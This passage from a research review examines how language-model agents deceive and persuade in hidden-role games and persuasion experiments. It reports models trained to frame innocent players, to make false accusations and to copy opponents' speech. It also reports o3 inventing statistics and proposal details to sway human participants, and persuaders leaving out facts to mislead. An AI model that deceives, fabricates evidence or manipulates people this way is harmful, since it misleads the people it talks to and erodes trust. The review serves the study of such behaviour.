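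Wang and colleagues suggest that ReCon helps the good side more than the evil one. When both sides used ordinary chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason before it answers), good won 15.0% of games and evil 85.0%. When both used ReCon, they report 19.4% for good and 70.6% for evil. These add up to only 90%, so probably at least one figure is a misprint or some games went uncounted. They also had GPT-4 judge more than 2,300 statements, all from the good side, and it rated ReCon's better at concealing information.

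Extra reasoning can hurt players who must hide their roles. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* tests language models in Secret Hitler, in which a few fascists try to pass as liberals. Neither chain-of-thought prompting nor an internal memory improved performance, and win rates in the fascist roles were up to 23.2% worse with these additions.

### Rewarding a speaker for changing minds

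In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play a game based on Among Us. They taught the agents to predict facts about the game from the discussion, and rewarded them according to how much their messages influenced other agents. This doubled win rates compared with standard reinforcement learning.

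The agents learned to accuse suspects and provide evidence. Players use these skills to hunt an impostor, so the doubled win rate is evidence about honest persuasion rather than deception. It also doesn't show that the agents track beliefs, because the training program measures how listeners react to a message, and the speaker never needs that information during a game.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) later trained an agent to deceive other players as the Minion in One Night Werewolf. The Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins with the werewolf's side. The agent picked an innocent victim and earned a higher reward when the other players voted for that victim and not for the werewolf.

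All five trained models got better at this, DeepSeek-7B the most. Between the first and last 20 training steps, the rate at which other players voted for the chosen victim rose by 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B, 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and between 2.1% and 5.8% for the other three. The werewolf side's win rate rose by 48.0% for DeepSeek-7B and by between 4.1% and 16.5% for the rest. So a small model can learn to protect a werewolf when it is rewarded for votes against the chosen victim. The reward depends on votes and not on anyone's beliefs, so a response model would be enough to earn it.

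In another experiment, they trained agents in fixed Avalon roles and rewarded them only for winning. The Minion, Merlin and an ordinary good player showed no steady improvement. The Assassin, who can win the game at the end by naming Merlin, improved clearly, and its messages got shorter. It often just agreed briefly during the missions and saved its effort for the final guess. Its side won more because it got better at inferring who Merlin was.

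### A table of roles that helped the wrong side

In the largest experiment with an added belief model, Gao and colleagues found that Werewolf agents seldom acted on the role probabilities they received. The agents played 1,080 games, each with three werewolves, a seer, a witch who can save one player and poison another, a hunter and three ordinary villagers. For each agent, a program outside the language model kept a table of the probability that each other player held each role, and updated it after every claim, vote or death.

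The updates work on log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and each event changes them by:

change = weight of the evidence × direction × credibility of the source

Suppose Ben's table gives Emil a 30% chance of being a werewolf, and a player who claims to be the seer accuses Emil. With an invented weight of 2, a direction of +1 and a credibility of 0.6, the log-odds rise by 2 × 1 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the probability becomes 59%. If Ben gives the speaker a credibility of only 0.1, the probability rises to 34%. The calculation concerns only who Emil is and how reliable the speaker is. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not model nested beliefs, such as what one player thinks another believes about a third.

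In 200 pairs of games with matching random seeds, the good side won 41 games (20.5%) when no agent saw a table and 78 (39.0%) when every agent saw its own. The good side won only with the tables in 58 pairs and only without them in 21. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference.

The obvious explanation is that the tables helped villagers spot werewolves. If so, giving tables only to the good side should have produced most of the gain:

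| Agents who saw a table | Games | Good side's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% |
| Good side only | 150 | 25.3% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% |
| Everybody | 200 | 39.0% |

Giving the table to the good side alone had no clear effect, since a gain of about 5 points could easily be chance at this sample size. Giving it to the werewolves alone helped the good side more, by about 11 points, which means the werewolves played worse with it. The difference between the two conditions is only nine games and could also be chance. But if the table helped whichever side held it, the good side should have gained more from having the table than from the werewolves having it, and the werewolves should not have done worse with it.

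In the games where only the werewolves had tables, the top suspect in the table was a werewolf about 90% of the time, presumably because the table mostly listed their own partners. The table might have distracted the werewolves, or made them talk more like players who know who the werewolves are. Nobody has tested either idea.

The 21% agreement between tables and actions also pools the two sides, and a werewolf has every reason not to vote for its partners. Agreement was 37% when only the good side had tables and 9% when only the werewolves did. Villagers therefore followed their tables more than the pooled figure suggests, though they still departed from them in most decisions. When the researchers pressed agents harder to follow the table, agreement rose only from 25% to 28%. The good side won 36.2% of games instead of 41.2%, a difference well within chance.

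Witches with tables poisoned someone in 11 of 200 games, compared with 29 without, and killed 4 innocent players instead of 22. The tables might have changed behaviour whatever numbers they contained, because a witch who sees a list of uncertain percentages might become more careful. Giving agents tables with shuffled numbers would test this, but the researchers have not done so. The agents without tables also received a prompt designed for tables with the contents removed, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues therefore call the improvement an association and do not claim to know its cause.

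The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The good side won 39% of 200 games when everybody saw a table, but 30% of 100 games when that condition was repeated with more games running at once. That difference could be due to chance, and so could much of the ordering in the table above.

The Avalon agent in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* also infers beliefs outside the language model, using a probabilistic model, and leaves the conversation to the language model. It won 67% of its games in a controlled study with people. This result supports using a separate program for inference, but the study did not test whether a lying agent gains from estimating who suspects it.

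### Learning to deceive from wins alone

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, got much larger gains without giving the agent a belief model. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Werewolf and two other hidden-role games, and its win rate against the much larger Gemma-3-27B rose from 33% to 81%.

Part of that rise, to 57%, came from first training the model to imitate turns from 292 games that stronger models had won. The rest came from reinforcement learning, in which the model played one seat and received a reward for a win and a penalty for a loss. It played every deal of roles eight times, so that training compared its results only within the same deal.

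Comparing eight attempts at the same deal may be why they succeeded where Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, who also rewarded only the result, saw scores rise and fall without lasting improvement in most of the games they tried. A win can come from a lucky deal or an opponent's blunder, and the comparison removes some of that luck. Starting from a model that had already learned to copy good play presumably helped too.

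The 81% covers games on both the hidden side, which has to deceive, and the majority side, which has to catch the deceivers. He, Li and colleagues also report results for each side separately, pooled over the three training games and three others. They tested the model against Gemma and against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played against in training.

| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 training steps |
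|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, against Qwen3.8 | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden, against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden, against Qwen3.8 | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The majority side's improvement carried over almost completely to the new opponent, Qwen3.8. Reinforcement learning added 22 points for the hidden side against Gemma but none against Qwen3.8, so what the model learned about deception was specific to Gemma.

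Its lies changed as well. Based on labels from Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of hidden players' speeches containing known falsehoods fell from 13% after imitation to 8%, while accusations against players they knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 34%. The game record can expose a false claim about what happened, but it seldom disproves an accusation. Hidden players also copied their opponents more, and partway through training 45% of their speeches closely repeated something an opponent had said, up from 2%. In one game of Chameleon, a hidden player who didn't know the secret word repeated an innocent player's accusation almost word for word, and the whole table voted out another innocent player.

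### Whether belief tracking grew inside the trained model

Training against wary listeners can in principle produce a belief tracker, and a model that considered what its listeners know would be expected to move away from checkable falsehoods, as this one did. But the game record is public, so any player can use it to check a claim, and the model could learn to avoid such falsehoods without distinguishing one listener from another. Copying what innocent players say requires even less, since an agent can sound innocent this way without any idea of who suspects it.

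The failure against Qwen3.8 is also evidence against belief tracking, though not decisive evidence. An agent that inferred its listeners' suspicions from their replies should notice that its usual accusations weren't working and try something else, whereas an agent relying on learned habits would keep making them. But the hidden side found Qwen3.8 harder to fool from the start, and a belief tracker trained only against Gemma might misread how another model forms suspicions. Training against several opponents and testing on a new one would make a lack of adaptation easier to interpret.

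A more direct test would be to ask the model who suspects it, before and after training, at the same moments in the same recorded games. If training improved its lies but not its answers, belief tracking would be an unlikely explanation, unless the model tracked beliefs in a form it could not put into words. If the answers improved too, the researcher would still have to change what one listener knew and see whether the model changed its plan. He, Li and colleagues labeled speeches in which a player reasons about what another player knows or intends, but in a spot check only about six of eight such labels were correct.

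Mirakhor's (2026) benchmark, AmongUs-X, tests whether language-model agents deceive or win by other means, and elicits their beliefs at fixed points in the game's meetings. It covers 21 families of models and more than 8,700 games, and measures detection, deception and influence separately. Running it on a model before and after training on wins would show whether the model also came to understand the other players better.

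### The comparison still missing

Of these experiments, only *MultiMind* reports an agent that explicitly estimated how much each player suspected it and did better as the hidden player. This gives modest support to the claim that belief tracking helps deceivers, because the agent's lead over a plain agent could just about be due to chance, and the search may account for some or all of it. ReCon's results for the evil side and the LLM-instructed agent's good performance support only the weaker claim that a deceiver benefits from thinking about what to say. Gao and colleagues' tables contain inferences about players' roles, and werewolves who received them did worse. The trained Minion and the trained Qwen model both became better deceivers without being given a belief model.

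*MultiMind* left open whether its benefit comes from modeling players' beliefs, and a fairly small experiment could settle this. The experiment would keep the search the same and change only how candidate statements are scored. One version would use the suspicion network, another would use the same network with its predictions shuffled among the listeners and suspects, and a third would predict only how people will vote, without estimating what they believe. If the shuffled version did as well as the original, the benefit would come from drafting many statements. If the vote predictor did as well, predicting players' responses would be enough.

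Such an experiment would need many more games than the 50 per version that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues played. Reliably distinguishing a werewolf that wins 71% of its games from one that wins 58% takes about 210 games for each. Distinguishing 71% from the LLM-instructed agent's 67% takes about 2,100 for each. Even the larger number looks feasible, since the team had already generated 5,300 games between language models in about 77 hours to train the network.

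## Persuasion tests in which the target's mind is hidden or shown

Suppose Dana, the werewolf, talks Ben into voting for Emil. She may have known what Ben suspected and fitted her argument to it, or she may have given a fluent speech that would have swayed most people. It is hard to tell which from a Werewolf game, because nobody has a reliable record of Ben's beliefs, the other speakers also change them, and a researcher cannot stop Ben from being swayed by fluency alone.

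A better test would use a target whose knowledge and values the researcher sets, and that changes its choice only when it learns something relevant to those values. The researcher could then show the persuader this knowledge and these values, or hide them, and compare the results. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, did this with people and with o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI.

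### Choosing among three proposals

In MindGames, a policy-persuasion task, a persuader and a target exchange messages about three proposals on a topic such as AI policy. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't change three things: the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine facts, three for each proposal, and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. The target knows five. It prefers the proposal that scores highest on what it knows, with one point for each effect it likes and minus one for each effect it dislikes.

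In the researchers' example, the persuader wants A, while the target would like more of all three things and at first prefers C. It doesn't know that A speeds up development, that C reduces safety, or that B increases both development speed and trust. Suppose the five facts it does know give C one point and the others none:

| What the target knows | A | B | C | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
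| The original five facts | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (in a tie it keeps its earlier choice) |
| Also that C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also both facts about B | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader has to state two facts and keep quiet about two others. The right choice of facts depends on the target. If the target disliked fast development, hearing that A speeds up development would count against A.

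A successful persuader says nothing false but still deceives the target in the functional sense, because the target now wrongly believes that A suits it best. The deception is mild, since the target still does better with A than it would have with C.

Guessing rarely works. If a persuader states *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of stating both useful facts and neither harmful one is:

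P = (7/9)ⁿ − 2(6/9)ⁿ + (5/9)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of avoiding the two harmful facts, and the other two terms remove the cases in which a useful fact never came up. The overall chance is highest at six facts, where it is 7.5%.

A persuader who is shown what the target knows and likes can win with a single message. If this is hidden, the persuader has to ask. Two questions would be enough ("What do you know about the proposals?" and "What do you like?"), and the persuader would then have only 16 combinations of the four missing facts to consider.

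### A target that ignores rhetoric

Moore and colleagues ran the task with three kinds of target. The first was a "rational bot", a program that believes every fact about the proposals, answers questions truthfully, volunteers nothing and ignores all other appeals. The second was a person playing a role with assigned values, and the third was a person choosing by their own values. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

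| Target | Persuader | Mind hidden | Mind shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% of about 200 games | 65% of about 200 |
| Rational bot | People | 29% of 202 | 22% of 199 |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% of 43 | 66% of 35 |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% of 44 | 35% of 62 |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% of 23 | 94% of 18 |
| People with their own values | People | 37% of 57 | 54% of 48 |

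Against the bot, o3 could work out which facts to state when it was shown the target's mind, but did no better than random guessing when the mind was hidden. With the mind hidden, it asked an average of 4.7 questions and stated 5.3 facts per game, more than twice as many facts as it needed. People asked an average of 6.1 questions and stated 2.5 facts. Moore and colleagues call o3's approach scattershot and the human one surgical.

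Human participants did slightly worse when they could see the target's mind, so many of them apparently didn't use that information. Over up to five games each, some never won and others always did, so the 29% is an average over people who had worked out the task and people who hadn't.

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reported an earlier round of the research, which is the source of the human figures. It found a similar pattern with o1-preview, an older reasoning model. The model succeeded 78% of the time when the target's mind was shown, but its success rate was 11 percentage points lower than people's when the mind was hidden. On its first turn, it stated 2.3 facts on average, while people stated 0.5 and mostly asked questions.

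The 2025 study also tested variants of the hidden condition, with 20 games each, to find out why o1-preview failed when it couldn't see the target's mind. Suggesting that it might ask about the target's preferences didn't help much. Showing it a complete successful game raised its success rate from about 20% to 60%. Making it choose on every turn between stating facts and asking questions, in a fixed format, raised the rate to 80%, about as high as when the target's mind was shown.

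o1-preview could use the target's answers once it had them, but it tended not to ask. Moore and colleagues think that knowing to ask is essential to theory of mind, because it shows that the persuader recognizes gaps in its model of the target. A more modest explanation is that o1-preview tended to open with its case, and the fixed format prevented this. Either way, a model that opens this way will often talk to a target without finding out what the target believes.

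### Targets who can be talked round

Although o3 failed to persuade the bot, it succeeded with people playing assigned roles in 51% of games when their minds were hidden, which suggests that persuading people does not require the same skill. Human persuaders succeeded in 34%, but there were so few games that the gap could be due to chance. When the persuaders could see the target's mind, o3 succeeded in 66% of games and humans in 35%, a gap too large to put down to chance.

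With the mind hidden, o3 did this while asking only 0.4 questions a game. People often volunteered information that the bot would not have revealed, with questions such as "Which option should I pick to maximize environmental benefits?" That might have made the hidden condition close to the shown one, and o3 could then have chosen facts to suit each person.

To check, Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts. In o3's games with the mind hidden, the bot would have chosen o3's proposal 2% of the time, the same figure as for human persuaders. Most of the successful conversations therefore left out at least one of the two right facts or included a wrong one, whatever the target had volunteered.

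Part of the difference arises because the bot sticks to its own choice in ties, where a person might go along with the other player. Across both conditions and both kinds of persuader, people made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games and an equally good one in another 20%. In the remaining 19% they chose something better for them, judged by all nine facts, and they almost never chose something worse. Being persuaded was often good for them, whereas a villager in Werewolf seldom benefits from voting with a werewolf.

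In one transcript, the proposals concerned a school's lunch menu, and the target preferred A because it improved animal welfare and kept student choice high. o3 replied that extra options would cause "15-20 % food-waste" and that studies showed too much choice led children to eat worse. The target wavered and then accepted B. The persuader is told only whether each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, so o3 must have added the waste figure itself. o3 was responding closely to what the target had just said, which a response model can do.

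Moore and colleagues' control analysis gives little support to their suggestion that o3 persuaded people partly by flooding them with information. Games with more facts were not reliably more successful in either experiment with people, and among the role-players, longer messages were associated with less success.

### When the choice is the target's own

In the third experiment, the targets' values came from a survey they had first answered about what they cared about. Persuaders could now succeed by changing what a target wanted as well as what the target knew. When the target's mind was hidden, o3 succeeded in 43% of games and people in 37%, which is no real difference. When persuaders could see the survey answers, o3 succeeded in 94% and people in 54%.

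The rise from 43% to 94% looks like the best evidence in these experiments that seeing the target's mind helps in persuading real people. But it rests on 23 games and 18 games, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers put back the games they had excluded. o3's lead over people when the mind was shown remained significant with those games included.

o3 also made up details when one target asked how a proposal for ocean energy would help marine life. It described floating turbines with shielded blades, artificial reefs and a 2% levy to restore kelp and coral, and the target eventually chose that proposal. According to the researchers' 2025 account, the task prevents persuaders from giving the bot false information, but o3 seems to have had no such restriction with people. The analysis counts the facts and questions in each game but not the fabrications, so some of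 o3's success with people may come simply from made-up evidence.

### How far the conclusion holds

Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed without "planning theory of mind", their term for planning how to change someone's behaviour by understanding how mental states cause it. They think o3 relies on learned associations between situations and persuasive moves, which is close to a response model.

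The evidence that o3 lacks the ability is weaker than the evidence that it didn't need the ability. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that its failure with the bot could reflect weak multi-step planning, limited working memory or trouble tracking who knows what. The bot also cooperates as little as possible, and models that learned from human conversation may depend on the hints that people normally give. GPT-4o had to recognise each fact or question in a message before the bot could respond to it. In a check of 74 messages from all three experiments, GPT-4o missed the facts in 8 of the 34 messages that stated any.

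The experiments with people excluded many games. The second dropped 182 of 413 because the target's first choice, made before any conversation, did not fit the values they had been given. Another 47 games were never finished, which left 184. The third experiment lost 276 of 422 games for the same two reasons, including about three-quarters of o3's completed games. The persuader can't have caused a choice made before the conversation, so the exclusions needn't favour either side. But they leave small samples and suggest that many targets found the task confusing.

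The chance baseline is also too low for human targets. Moore and colleagues compared persuaders' success with people to the 7.5% that random facts would achieve with the bot. But a person who lost track and picked one of the three proposals at random would choose the persuader's a third of the time. Human persuaders' success rates in the role-playing games, 34% and 35%, are about the same. o3's 51% is higher, but the margin is not large for 43 games.

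The best-supported finding is that the facts that persuaded people would hardly ever have persuaded a target that responded only to facts tailored to its knowledge and values. This holds for human persuaders as well as for o3, so it isn't specific to language models.

### Differences from Diplomacy and Werewolf

The policy-persuasion task rewards the persuader for leaving out information, while a werewolf has to claim a false role and defend it. The persuader has no secret identity to protect, so it doesn't need to estimate how much others suspect it.

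The targets also had little reason to be suspicious, since their screen told them, "You should listen to the other player to help make your choice." A villager in Werewolf knows that somebody at the table is lying and hears other players contradict the liar. Like the bot, such a villager discounts charm, but the villager also doubts stated facts. Neither o3's failure with the bot nor its success with people predicts how it would do against such a player.

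The shown condition reveals what the target knows and what the target wants at once. In Werewolf, the rules already determine what villagers want, which is to find the werewolves. o3's large gain against the bot might come mostly from learning the target's values, which would be of little use to Dana. An experiment that showed only the target's knowledge would be more relevant to her.

Asking questions is also harder in these games. The bot answers truthfully, but Ben may lie about whom he suspects, and a player who keeps asking who suspects her may look guilty. In Diplomacy, asking about an ally's plans can reveal the asker's own.

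### Newer models on related tests

The newest model in the published results for the policy-persuasion task is o3, and models have improved a lot since. Several 2026 studies test newer models on parts of the same problem.

When everything is visible, GPT-5 can plan to give someone a false belief. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models goals such as making one character believe that an object is still in a room it has left. The models could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but not talk to them. To succeed, they had to track who had seen what. GPT-5 achieved 350 of 440 goals that involved a false belief and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants.

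Slater and colleagues also turned each goal into questions about the finished story. In 74 of the 440 cases, GPT-5 achieved the goal but got at least one matching question wrong, and in 62 it answered them all correctly but failed to achieve the goal. Its answers about beliefs were therefore a poor guide to whether it could act on them, which is a problem for anyone who relies on belief probes. The characters obeyed every instruction, so the study didn't test how GPT-5 handles resistance.

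Models do worse when they have to infer the other player's belief from behaviour. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used a game in which two players repeatedly choose between two options. The seeker wins a round if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. The model's opponents were programs that estimate its next choice, so the researchers knew exactly what each opponent believed about the model.

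GPT-5.4 picked the best move in 36 of 54 recorded situations when it relied on its own estimate of what the opponent believed about it, and in 52 when the researchers gave it the true belief. In a separate set of games, its reports of the opponent's belief had a root mean square error of about 16 percentage points, compared with about 11 for always answering 50%. The improvement from 36 to 52 is the nearest equivalent in a newer model to o3's gap between the hidden and shown conditions, and it involves the kind of belief a werewolf cares about. But the 54 situations come from only six matches, and a simple rule for reacting to the supplied number could account for the improvement.

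Language models can still play such games well. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 outperformed people at a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to different depths, and seemed to adjust its own depth to match theirs. The researchers inferred this adjustment by fitting models of reasoning to GPT-5's choices, but as Xie and colleagues point out, such a model can fit the choices well without identifying the computation behind them.

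A second game in the same study shows more clearly that a model can play better without predicting its opponent accurately. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Sohail and colleagues told some models to predict the employer's choice before making their own. With this prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were right less than half the time.

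Skill with persuasive writing may similarly be separate from skill at reading minds. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) used 200 Reddit threads in which one reply had changed the original poster's mind and another had not. The strongest model slightly beat the best of three human participants at picking the successful reply, but the best person was better at predicting the poster's next belief, emotion and intention. Each person answered only 20 questions on the reply-picking task. The successful replies were also 56% longer on average, so a model could have done fairly well by favouring length.

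Real people are hard to simulate as targets of persuasion. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" and asked them after each message how far they agreed. About half barely changed their views. The others shifted a lot early on, then moved partly back. When ordinary language models played the target, even a naive persuader could shift their views. Most agents in hidden-role experiments are also tested against language models, and those that do well may find people much harder to persuade.
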